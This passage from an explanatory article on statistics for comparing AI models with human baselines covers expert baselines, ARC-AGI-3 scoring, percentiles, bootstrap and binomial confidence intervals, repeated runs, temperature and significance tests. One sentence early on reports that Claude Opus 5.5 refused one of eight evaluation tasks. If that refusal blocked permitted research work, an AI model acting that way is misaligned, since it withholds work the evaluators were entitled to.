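Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its lead was much smaller on the quality of the final result, where it scored 1.14 (interval 1.01 to 1.31) on a scale where 0 is a deliberately weak solution set and 1 is the best expert.

The human score in these figures is the best expert attempt on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each of them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The 24 attempts covered eight tasks, with at least two experts on each, so the model was compared with the best of about three experts per task, not the best of 24. If experts' results followed a normal distribution, the best of three would be about 0.85 standard deviations above the average expert, and the best of 24 about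 1.95.

The rule still favours people, because Jaffe and Sherburn averaged the model's results over six runs per task but counted only the humans' best attempt. Opus 5.5's lead would have been larger if they had compared it with the average expert.

The interval from 1.15 to 4.37 does not account for uncertainty from the choice of experts. Jaffe and Sherburn computed it by repeatedly redrawing the tasks and the model's runs at random, but kept the experts' results fixed. With only two or three experts per task, choosing different ones could have changed the human standard considerably.

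Other details of the set-up affect how well the human score represents expert ability. An automatic monitor rejected experts' proposals 5.6 times per run on average, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, mostly because the descriptions were too vague to carry out. The rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten, so the experts were probably still learning how to work with the system. Since rejected proposals used no computing time, Jaffe and Sherburn do not regard them as clear evidence that the experts did worse than they could have.

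Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusal as missing data, though scoring it as a failure would have been stricter. Scoring everyone on the same seven tasks gives a multiplier of 2.25, so the missing task does not explain the lead.

### "Humans can solve 100% of the environments"

When *ARC-AGI-3* launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve 100% of its environments and that the leading AI systems scored below 1%, but the two percentages measure different things.

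The human figure comes from the rule for choosing environments. Ten members of the public tried each environment once, without instructions. The foundation considered an environment for the benchmark only if at least two of the ten completed every level. Those that fell short went back to their developers for revision. At least two people have therefore completed every environment in the benchmark, however well the average player did. This corresponds to the row in the summary table above for problems that at least two people solved.

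The rule guarantees an average success rate of only 20% among the testers. The true average is higher, since six or more people solved many of the environments. Some environments may be harder than they looked in testing. If only a tenth of the public could solve an environment, there would still be a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers would solve it.

The data may also leave out quick failures, because the foundation counted a session as an attempt only if it lasted more than 30 actions. It recorded 2,893 attempts on 414 candidate environments, or about seven per environment.

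The AI score measures efficiency. For each level, the foundation's human baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle counts when the number of people is even. To score the AI on that level, the foundation divides the baseline by the AI's number of actions and squares the result, so a system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. Credit for beating the baseline is capped, later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero.

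People who fail a level do not affect its baseline. Suppose four of ten people finish a level, in 20, 30, 40 and 80 actions. The baseline is 40. The benchmark's formula would give the slowest finisher 25% and the six who failed zero, so the average of all ten would be below 40%. A score of 100% therefore corresponds to a typical successful player, who may be one of the best three in ten on a hard level.

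This distinction mattered little when AI systems scored below 1%, but it matters now that their scores have risen so fast. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb", quotes the foundation's result of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard set-up. That is below the human baseline but may well be above what the average member of the public would score.

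### Placing a model on the human scale

A percentile is the share of people who score below a given point. It is often easier to interpret than a gap between averages, because a model that scores 0.1 above the human average could be ahead of nearly everyone if people's scores are similar, but only slightly more than half if they vary widely. Estimating a percentile therefore requires good information about how much people's scores vary, and small samples provide little.

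Leelawat and Griffin scored their five students and the models on 37 questions from 11 detective cases, after one practice case. Players read an introduction, then visited locations one at a time to collect clues, and answered all the questions again after each visit. Each answer earned 0 to 3 points. The overall score combines the score for the final answers with the average score along the way, so it rewards solving a case early.

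The students scored 1.80, 1.61, 1.55, 1.29 and 0.89, for an average of 1.43. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 2.10. To convert GPT-5's score into a percentile, Leelawat and Griffin assumed that human scores follow a normal distribution. The standard deviation of the students' scores is 0.31, so GPT-5 is about 2.1 standard deviations above their average, at the 98th percentile.

Small choices in the calculation change the result. The standard deviation of 0.31 comes from dividing the sum of the squared differences by five. The usual formula for a sample divides by four, which gives 0.35 and lowers GPT-5 to the 97th percentile. Five scores also give only a rough estimate of the average and the spread. Allowing for this lowers the chance that a new student from the same population would score below GPT-5 to about 92%.

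Without the assumption of a normal distribution, the data support a much weaker claim. The study directly observed only that GPT-5 beat all five students. If GPT-5 were better than just 55% of the population, it would still beat five randomly chosen people about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). The ranking alone therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that GPT-5 was above the 55th percentile. The estimate of the 98th percentile also depends on the shape of the distribution, which five people's scores can't confirm.

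### Separating people, questions and runs

Leelawat and Griffin measured the uncertainty with the bootstrap, the method used for the intervals in the guessing-game study. They resampled one part of the data at a time to see how much each part contributes to the uncertainty.

When the computer redraws the people, one draw might contain Player 1 twice and Players 3, 4 and 5 once each. Their average is 1.61 and their standard deviation is 0.19, which places GPT-5 above the 99th percentile. Another draw might contain Players 1 and 2 twice each and Player 5 once. Their average is 1.40 and their standard deviation is 0.42, which places GPT-5 at the 95th percentile.

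The same procedure works for the 37 questions and the model's five runs, and the computer can redraw people, questions and runs at once. Leelawat and Griffin did this for GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, an older model without extended reasoning that scored 1.45, close to the human average.

| What the computer redraws | GPT-5 (98th percentile) | GPT-4.1 (53rd percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 93 to 100 | 1 to 82 |
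| Questions only | 90 to 100 | 34 to 71 |
| Runs only | 96 to 98 | 45 to 61 |
| All three | 86 to 100 | 0 to 91 |

For GPT-5, the choice of people and the choice of questions contribute about equally to the uncertainty, and variation between runs contributes least. Running the model more often would therefore barely narrow the overall interval. Leelawat and Griffin conclude that GPT-5 is very likely in the top 14% of the student population, a more cautious claim than placing it at the 98th percentile.

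Leelawat and Griffin describe GPT-4.1 as performing at the average human level, but the interval from 0 to 91 is compatible with a model that scores below almost every student and with one that scores above nine in ten. The interval is this wide because many people score near the middle, so a small shift in the human average moves the model past a large share of them.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The bootstrap only reuses the observed scores, so no redrawn group contains a student who scored above 1.80 or below 0.89. With five people, it also tends to underestimate the spread. The percentile refers to the population the five came from, which is computer science undergraduates at University College London who answered an advertisement that mentioned solving detective cases. GPT-5's percentile could be higher among all adults and lower among experienced players of the game.

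### What published baselines leave out

Readers can judge a human score only if they know who the people were and what they did. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that researchers often claim "super-human" performance from human baselines that lack the rigor and documentation to support it. They draw on research in measurement theory and AI evaluation to build a framework for designing, running and reporting human baselines. They condensed it into a checklist, which they used to identify shortcomings in 115 published baselines. Researchers can also use the checklist to plan a study.

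*HumanVQA* (2026), a smaller audit, covers 101 reports on benchmarks that test models on images and text. Of these, 49 include a human baseline, and 47 give it a numerical score. Only one of the 49 states how long people had to answer, and only one gives their screen resolution. People with ten seconds per image could score very differently from people with ten minutes, and readers of the other 48 reports cannot tell how much time people had.

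*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, says developers should report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use during the test. Developers should also describe any differences between the human test and the AI test. If they summarize the human results with neither the mean nor the measure they use for the model, they should justify the choice. By that standard, both the best-expert rule in TasteVal and the middle-finisher rule in ARC-AGI-3 need a justification. The ARC Prize Foundation justifies its rule by saying that the middle finisher is efficient but still representative, and that a single unusual result hardly moves the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn give no reason for theirs.

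Cost is the main objection to rigorous baselines, but it applies mostly to large samples and highly paid participants, and much less to documentation. An expert attempt in TasteVal cost $9,123 on average, including salary, compared with $282 for a run of Opus 5.5. The 24 attempts came to about $219,000, which few research groups can spend. Ordinary volunteers cost far less. Lewis and Mitchell paid about $3,600 in total for the letter-string and matrix studies, not counting the website's charges. It costs almost nothing to report how many people took part, what they earned, who was excluded and why, and how their scores were combined into one number. Publishing each person's answers costs little more and lets readers calculate whichever summary they need.

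## The model's average and its binomial confidence interval

The standard error of a human average can come from the spread between people's scores. A model is a single system that fills one row of the data table, so researchers cannot calculate a standard error across participants for it. Instead, they usually calculate the model's error bar by treating the problems, which are the table's columns, as the sample.

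The two error bars in a typical chart therefore measure different things. In Webb and colleagues' charts, the bar on the human average shows how much that average would vary with new students, while the bar on GPT-3's average shows how much it would vary with new problems.

### The binomial standard error

Suppose a model would solve a share p of all the problems in some large pool, and researchers draw n of them at random. Each trial scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its average is p. A right answer is 1 − p above that average and a wrong answer is p below it. The variance is the average squared distance:

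p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent trials add up, so the number of right answers has variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n. Dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Lewis and Mitchell used this formula for people, but the intervals were too narrow because each person contributed several trials. It suits a model better because the model normally answers each problem once. The standard error is still too small when the problems come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage.

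### Three intervals for the same score

Nobody knows the true p, so the simplest method puts the observed accuracy, p̂, into the formula and extends the interval 1.96 standard errors either side. Statisticians call this the Wald interval:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

If a model solves 36 of 60 problems, its average is 60%. The standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40/60), or 0.063, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 72%.

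The Wald method fails on a smaller set with a higher score. In each of the 18 story analogies, the solver chooses which of two stories has the same causal structure as a third. Lewis and Mitchell found in Webb and colleagues' data that GPT-4 chose correctly on 16 of the 18 when the right story came first and on 11 when it came second. For 16 of 18, the Wald interval runs from 74% to 103%.

The Wald interval's upper limit of 103% is impossible, but its lower limit is a more serious problem because it looks reasonable. The Wald method calculates the standard error from the observed score. If a model with a true accuracy of 70% scores 89% by luck, the method uses 0.074, the standard error for 89%, instead of 0.108, the standard error for 70%. The score is 2.6 of the smaller standard errors above 70%, so the interval excludes the true accuracy. With the larger standard error, the score is only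 1.75 standard errors above 70%, which is well within the normal range of luck.

The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, corrects this. It contains every possible accuracy p that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed score. Finding the two ends means solving a quadratic equation, which gives

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

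The centre of this interval is slightly closer to 50% than the observed accuracy is. It almost exactly equals the accuracy the model would have had with two more right answers and two more wrong ones. For 36 right answers out of 60, the centre is 38/64, or 59%, and the interval runs from 47% to 71%. For 16 out of 18, the interval runs from 67% to 97%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, does not use the normal distribution. It uses the binomial probability that a model with true accuracy p gets k problems right out of n, which is the number of ways to choose k problems from n, multiplied by pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The lower limit is the accuracy at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of getting the observed score or higher. The upper limit is the accuracy at which it would have a 2.5% chance of getting the observed score or lower. For 16 of 18 problems, the exact interval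 runs from 65% to 99%. The lower limit is 65% because a model with a true accuracy of 65.3% solves at least 16 of 18 problems 2.5% of the time.

| Score | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 of 60 | 48% to 72% | 47% to 71% | 47% to 72% |
| 16 of 18 | 74% to 103% | 67% to 97% | 65% to 99% |
| 11 of 18 | 39% to 84% | 39% to 80% | 36% to 83% |
| 18 of 18 | 100% to 100% | 82% to 100% | 81% to 100% |
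| 6 of 6 | 100% to 100% | 61% to 100% | 54% to 100% |

With several hundred problems and a score that isn't close to 0% or 100%, the Wald and Wilson intervals are nearly the same. For 65 right out of 300, the Wald interval is 17.0% to 26.3% and the Wilson interval is 17.4% to 26.7%.

### How often each interval contains the true accuracy

An interval's coverage is the share of repeated studies in which it contains the true value. Statisticians can calculate it exactly for a given true accuracy and number of problems. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) did this for the Wald interval in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* and found that coverage was often too low and did not improve steadily with larger samples.

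| True accuracy | Problems | Coverage of the 95% Wald interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 | 95.1% |
| 50% | 40 | 91.9% |
| 80% | 30 | 94.6% |
| 80% | 98 | 92.8% |
| 99.5% | 591 | 94.5% |
| 99.5% | 592 | 79.2% |

Coverage drops suddenly in the last row because a model can only make a whole number of mistakes. If a model with a true error rate of 0.5% makes exactly one mistake in 591 problems, the upper limit of the interval for its error rate is 0.5006%, just above the true value. With one mistake in 592 problems, the upper limit is 0.4997%, just below it. The model makes exactly one mistake about 15% of the time, so one additional problem lowers coverage by about 15 percentage points.

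Textbooks usually warn against the Wald interval when the sample is small or the proportion is near 0 or 1. Brown and colleagues collected the warnings from 11 popular textbooks and found them unreliable. One common rule requires at least five expected successes and five expected failures. A test of 40 problems at a true accuracy of 50% has 20 of each, but the Wald interval's coverage is still only 91.9%.

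The Clopper–Pearson interval never has coverage below 95%, but it is wider than necessary, and Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative". It makes sense when a false claim of precision would be harmful. The Wilson interval has better coverage than the Wald interval, close to 95% for most accuracies, and is about as wide on average.

The Wilson interval can contain the true accuracy less often than it should when that accuracy is very close to 0% or 100%. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 99.75% solves every problem on a 60-problem test about 86% of the time, and the interval then contains the true accuracy. The other 14% of the time, the model makes at least one mistake and the interval ends at 99.7% or lower, below the true accuracy. Brown and colleagues show that coverage can fall to about 84% in such cases and give a small correction. They recommend the Wilson interval,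 or a similar Bayesian one, for samples of up to 40. For larger samples they prefer the simpler Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two right and two wrong answers and then applies the Wald formula.

Researchers who test language models still often use the Wald interval. In the position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using it on small benchmarks. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the normal distribution for averages of large samples.) They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models with true accuracies from 0% to 100%. Even with 100 questions, the Wald interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also did badly. The Wilson interval did well, and so did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. For a score of 16 out of 18,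 that Bayesian interval is 67% to 97%, the same as Wilson's to the nearest percentage point.

Bowyer and colleagues also found the problem in published results. On a test of 20 questions about using software tools and a mathematics competition with 15 questions, some models' Wald intervals extended past 100% or below 0%, and others shrank to a single point. They accept that the Wald method works well with thousands of questions, but don't name an exact minimum because it depends on the test. They argue that the better methods are as easy to use and no worse on large samples.

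### Perfect scores

The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary-school students, has six problems. If a model solves all six, the Wald standard error is √(1 × 0/6) = 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which, taken literally, would mean that six correct answers prove the model never fails.

A better approach is to ask how accurate a model must be to get a perfect score reasonably often. A model with accuracy p solves n problems in a row with probability pⁿ. For n = 6, this probability is 5% when p is 61%, so a model that solves only three problems in five would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. A perfect score on six problems therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the model's accuracy is at least 61%. The exact interval in the table starts lower, at 54%, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, even though the accuracy can't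 be above 100%.

For longer tests, the rule of three gives the same kind of limit without a calculator. Solving pⁿ = 0.05 gives p = e^(−3.0/n), which is approximately 1 − 3/n. A perfect score on 60 problems therefore gives a lower limit of 95% on accuracy, and a perfect score on 300 problems gives 99%. The approximation is good above about 30 problems, but for six problems it gives 50% instead of the correct 61%.

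Perfect scores are now common even on fairly large tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four similar ones. On one lenient measure, which requires only one right answer in 16 attempts at a group, 14 of the 18 models scored 100%. For these models the bootstrap interval has zero width, as the Wald interval does, because every resample of a perfect score is also perfect. Kelly and colleagues switched to the Wilson interval for this measure. For a perfect score on n groups, its lower limit is n/(n + 3.84), so here the interval runs from 136/139.84, or 97.3%, to 100%.

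An interval for the olympiad is also calculated as if the six problems were drawn at random from a pool, although a committee chooses them for variety and difficulty. The interval is needed only for a claim about other olympiad problems, not for the statement that the model solved all six. The same interval applies to a contestant with a perfect score.

### Which problems, which prompt, which version

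*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as independent draws from an infinite set of unseen questions, and the interval estimates the model's average on that whole set. This assumption holds fairly well for letter strings that a program generates. It holds less well for Humanity's First Exam, which is not a random sample of easy questions because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had got it wrong.

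The formula also treats the mix of problem types as random, although researchers usually fix it. GPT-4 with code execution solved 40 of 60 shuffled-alphabet problems, which gives a binomial interval of about ±12 points. But the test had exactly ten problems of each of six types, as a new test with the same design would, and the model's scores differed widely between types. Calculating the variance within each type and then combining the six gives about ±7 points, so the binomial interval is too wide for a claim about these six types in equal numbers.

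The interval also doesn't account for changes in how researchers present the problems, such as the order of the answers. GPT-4 scored 89% when the right story came first, with a Wilson interval of 67% to 97%, but 61% on the same stories in the other order. People were right 78% of the time in either order (292 of 373 answers and 272 of 347).

With 18 stories, the difference between the two orders is uncertain, and the Wilson intervals overlap. When Lewis and Mitchell repeated the test, GPT-4 solved 18 of 18 with the right story first and 13 of 18 with it second. The repeat makes it less likely that the original difference was an accident of one run, but it is weak evidence about other stories because both tests used the same 18.

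Researchers also choose among prompts, which can raise a score in a way the interval does not reflect. Lewis and Mitchell tried several prompt formats for the letter strings and digit matrices and reported the one that worked best. This choice favoured the models, which strengthens their conclusion that the models were less robust than people. The same choice would be a reason to doubt a study that claimed a model was better than people.

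Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much such choices matter. He varied the prompt wording, the temperature and, where an AI model did the scoring, the choice of that model. In his applications to safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included this variation, so a normal analysis would have understated the uncertainty by a factor of about two to three.

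Larger samples make this problem worse. In simulations with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, Messing used a single prompt and a single AI judge to predict the votes. With 100 comparisons, the ordinary 95% interval covered the average over all the prompts and judges reasonably often. With 2,000, it covered that average 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed the interval but left it centred on the result for one prompt and one judge.

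Reasoning tests with a fixed answer key are probably less affected, because they need no AI judge. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, the choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in Messing's estimate and the wording of the prompt for less than 3%. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off before the model gave a letter. If he had marked those answers wrong, the share of the variance due to prompts would have risen to 70%.

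A confidence interval for one version of a model doesn't apply to later versions, even if they have the same name. Lewis and Mitchell tested two later versions of GPT-4 on the matrices and stories and found that neither was more accurate than the older version, which researchers could not have known without running the tests again.

### Asking each problem more than once

Miller separates the randomness of a model's answers from the choice of problems. Let xᵢ be the model's long-run chance of solving problem i. Its score on one attempt is

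sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

where εᵢ is the luck of that attempt and averages zero. The variance of the model's average over n problems then has two parts:

variance of the average = (variance of xᵢ + average variance of εᵢ)/n

The variance of xᵢ comes from differences in difficulty between problems, and the variance of εᵢ comes from the model's randomness. For a single run, the two add up to p(1 − p), whatever their relative sizes. The binomial interval from one run therefore already includes the randomness of the answers. Running the model again can make the interval narrower, but is not needed to account for that randomness.

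If each problem's score is the average of K answers, the luck partly cancels and its variance falls to 1/K of the original. The variance due to the choice of problems stays the same. In Miller's example, the xᵢ are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the variance of xᵢ is 1/12 and the average variance of εᵢ is 1/6. The table uses this example with 60 problems.

| Answers per problem | Total answers | Variance of the average, relative to one answer | Standard error |
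|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100% | 0.065 |
| 2 | 120 | 67% | 0.053 |
| 4 | 240 | 50% | 0.046 |
| 6 | 360 | 44% | 0.043 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 33% | 0.037 |

The first few repetitions help most, and no number of them brings the standard error below 0.037. Adding new problems reduces the standard error more than repeating old ones. Asking 120 different problems once each takes half as many answers as asking 60 problems four times each, and gives the same standard error, 0.046. Repetition makes sense when good problems are scarce, as with the 18 stories, or when a model is so inconsistent that chance accounts for most of the variance.

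Researchers sometimes mistakenly pool the repeated answers. With six answers to each of 60 problems, the binomial formula with n = 360 gives a standard error of 0.026, but the correct one is 0.043. This is the same pseudoreplication that affected the human averages, except that the answers are grouped by problem instead of by person. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each problem, then calculating the standard error from those averages. When the answer is a single word or letter, researchers can sometimes read off the probability that the model gives it, which removes the random variation in the model's answers without any repetition.

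Another common practice is to report how much the average varies between complete runs of the same problems. This measures only the model's randomness. Messing gives the example of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. The intervals on its public leaderboard reflect only repeated runs, and they do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When he also allowed for variation between tasks and between the programs that connect a model to the computer, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

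Messing concludes that readers should treat confidence intervals based only on reruns as a lower bound on the uncertainty. That is right for a claim about the model's general ability. For a claim about these 89 tasks alone, the variation between runs is the appropriate measure, because the tasks would be the same every time.

### Why temperature zero does not help

Webb and colleagues, and Lewis and Mitchell, both set the temperature to zero. In Miller's analysis, this does not necessarily remove uncertainty, because it can turn randomness that researchers could have averaged out over repeated answers into variation between problems, which they cannot.

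Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, it always gets a question right if that chance is above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise. Every xᵢ becomes either 0 or 1, and their variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is no more precise than before, and further runs no longer improve precision, so the smallest achievable variance is three times as large.

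Lowering the temperature can also change the average. If the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from one third to 1, its accuracy at normal temperature is 67%. At temperature zero its accuracy is 75%, because every chance above one half becomes a certainty. Both figures are correct, but for different settings. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variance, unless the purpose is to study the model at that temperature.

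Temperature zero does not always make runs identical in practice. Messing cites a study by Yuan and colleagues in which technical differences in how computers run a model produced standard deviations of up to nine percentage points in accuracy at temperature zero. *Pseudowords as probes*, a 2026 paper comparing people and models on invented words, had GPT-4o choose between two options three times for each item at temperature zero. GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times for only 32% of the items in one experiment and 36% in another. Three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time. However, a model that should have been fully deterministic on the researchers' own computers gave consistent answers on only 49% to 58% of items, so something else, such as the presentation of the items, may have varied between the runs.

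### One try and consistent success

An average over repeated runs measures how often a model succeeds, but a user may also care whether it succeeds every time. Humanity's First Exam measures both. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each of the 544 questions six times. Accuracy is the share of these answers that are right. To measure consistency, they calculated the chance that four answers chosen at random from the six to a question are all right, then multiplied the chances for the four questions in a group. This gives the probability that all 16 answers are right.

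A single mistake has a large effect on this measure. Suppose a model answers each of the four questions in a group six times and gets one question wrong once. Its accuracy on the group is 23 out of 24, or 96%. But there are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to that question, and only five leave out the wrong answer, so the model's consistency score for the group is 33%.

The five best models had 96% to 98% accuracy on a single try and averaged 85.8% on consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try (91.2% against 97.8%) and 29.4 points behind on consistency (63.0% against 92.4%). The gap is wider on consistency partly because small error rates add up over 16 answers.

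GPT-6.2 Astra failed a few questions nearly every time and solved almost all the others every time, so repeating the questions adds little to the precision of its average. If its mistakes had been spread randomly over all its answers, it would have given 16 right answers in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶), much less often than it actually did. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, was far less consistent. It was right 68.7% of the time on a single try, got at least one of four answers right 83.6% of the time, and got all four right 52.6% of the time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model failed all six times.

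Kelly and colleagues calculated their intervals by redrawing whole groups of questions, which keeps repeated answers and similar questions together. This gives ±1.5 points for GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try accuracy. Pooling all 3,264 answers in the binomial formula would have given ±0.5.

The human results can be compared with the models' average accuracy but not with their consistency scores, because nobody answered the same question six times or tried its three variants. Four people each answered one question from each group, once, and were right 90.8% of the time. This figure was 80.3% on the original set, before Kelly and colleagues removed every group whose question fewer than three of the four people solved.

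## Testing the difference between people and a model

Readers usually judge whether a model really did better than people by checking whether the two error bars on a chart overlap. On the charts by Webb and colleagues, the error bar for people shows one standard error, while the one for the model shows a 95% interval. Checking for overlap would be unreliable even if both error bars were 95% intervals.

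### Overlapping intervals

Suppose people average 60%, a model averages 70%, and each average has a standard error of 3 points. The 95% intervals run from 54.1% to 65.9% and from 64.1% to 75.9%. The difference has a p-value of about 0.02, although many readers would conclude from the overlapping intervals that it is not significant.

The overlap misleads because both true averages could be 65% only if the people scored unusually low and the model unusually high in the same study. Either could happen by chance, but both happening together is much less likely.

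A proper test needs the standard error of the difference. Chance variation in either average changes the gap between them, so the two variances add up, even though we subtract one average from the other:

standard error of the difference = √(SE² for people + SE² for the model)

In the example, the standard error of the difference is √(3² + 3²), or 4.24 points. The 10-point gap is 2.36 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would occur in 1.8% of studies if the true averages were equal. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.7 to 18.3 points.

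When two averages have equal standard errors, their difference is significant if it is more than 2.77 (1.96 × √2) times that standard error. The table shows how large the difference is when the error bars just touch.

| What the error bars show | Gap when they touch, in standard errors | P-value at that gap |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error for both | 2.00 | 0.16 |
| One standard error for people, 95% interval for the model | 2.96 | 0.04 |
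| 95% interval for both | 3.92 | 0.006 |

If the 95% confidence intervals of two independent averages don't overlap, the difference between the averages is significant. If the error bars show one standard error and they overlap, the difference is not significant. If 95% intervals overlap, or one-standard-error bars don't, a calculation is needed to tell whether the difference is significant.

In the mixed format in the middle row, overlap between the error bars is a nearly correct test of significance when the standard errors are equal, but they rarely are. In the digit-matrix experiment, Webb and colleagues tested 40 students and gave GPT-3 1,280 problems, 40 from each of 32 subtypes. If the students' scores had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, their standard error would be about 4.0 points, compared with about 1.3 for GPT-3. The error bars would then stop overlapping at a gap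 of 6.5 points, but the difference would be significant only above 8.2. At a gap of 7 points, the bars would not overlap, but the p-value would be about 0.10.

### The standard error in the shuffled-alphabet study

In the shuffled-alphabet study, 196 people answered six problems each, for a total of 1,176 trials. Suppose people and the model are both 60% accurate, and the intraclass correlation between one person's answers is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3, or 2.5, so the variance of the human average is 2.5 × 0.24/1,176 and its standard error is 2.3 points. The model's standard error depends on how many problems it answered.

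| Problems the model answered | Standard error, people | Standard error, model | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 13.2 |
| 120 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| 600 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| Unlimited | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 | 4.4 |

In the preprint's test of GPT-4 with code execution, which used 120 problems, the model's score accounts for 80% of the variance of the difference. Doubling the number of people would lower the standard error only from 5.0 to 4.7 points, while giving the model 600 problems instead of 120 would lower it to 3.0. Model answers are also normally much cheaper to collect than human ones.

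### Comparing problem by problem

The formula above assumes that the two averages are independent. If people and the model answered the same problems, they are not, because problems that are hard for people are often hard for the model too. An unlucky draw of hard problems lowers both averages and changes the gap less than it changes either one. The general formula subtracts this shared variation:

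variance of the difference = variance for people + variance for the model − 2 × covariance

For each problem, researchers subtract the share of people who solved it from the model's score, then treat the differences as the data. This way, they don't need to calculate the covariance.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
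| Model, average of two runs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Difference | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

In the invented table of five people and four problems, the four differences between people and the model have a standard deviation of 0.129, so the standard error of their average is 0.129/√4, or 0.065. Treating the two rows as unrelated samples of problems would give a standard error of √(0.183² + 0.144²), or 0.233. The paired calculation is 3.6 times as precise with the same answers because people and the model did badly on the same problems.

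The paired standard error estimates how much the gap would vary if the same five people were given four new problems. A stronger group of five would raise the human score on all four problems together, and the spread of the differences would not reflect that increase.

Pairing by problem requires several people to have answered each problem, and the shuffled-alphabet problems received only about one human answer each on average. Pairing would have suited the story analogies in the 2023 paper, where 54 students saw the same 18 source stories as GPT-3 and each version of a story received about 27 human answers. Webb and colleagues instead compared the two groups without pairing, in a logistic regression.

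### Logistic regression, step by step

A difference between two averages doesn't account for other factors that affect the answers, such as the type of problem. Regression can include several such factors at once, and logistic regression is the usual kind when answers are either right or wrong. Each trial is one data point, and each factor that might affect the answer is called a predictor.

Logistic regression adds effects to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, called the log-odds. The odds are 3 for an accuracy of 75% and 1 for an accuracy of 50%. Adding points directly to a probability could give a total above 100%, but the log-odds can be any positive or negative number, so adding effects to them always gives a possible probability.

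The story analogies are a good example because they need only one predictor. GPT-3 judged 72 comparisons between stories. Webb and colleagues tested whether it did better than guessing, and their p-values are consistent with 51 correct answers, or 71%. The 54 students gave 972 answers, and the published odds ratio implies that about 844 of these, or 87%, were correct.

The odds of a right answer were 51/21 = 2.43 for GPT-3 and 844/128 = 6.59 for the students. The log-odds were therefore 0.89 and 1.89. The regression equation is

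log-odds of a right answer = a + b × model

where "model" is 0 for a student's answer and 1 for GPT-3's. Setting it to 0 shows that a is the students' log-odds, 1.89. Setting it to 1 shows that a + b is GPT-3's, so b = 0.89 − 1.89 = −1.00. This number is the regression coefficient.

Subtracting logarithms corresponds to dividing the original numbers, so raising e to the power b turns the coefficient into an odds ratio, e^(−1.00) = 0.37. GPT-3's odds of choosing the right story were 0.37 times the students' odds. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

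With a single yes-or-no predictor, the standard error of b depends only on the four counts of right and wrong answers:

√(1/51 + 1/21 + 1/844 + 1/128) = 0.276

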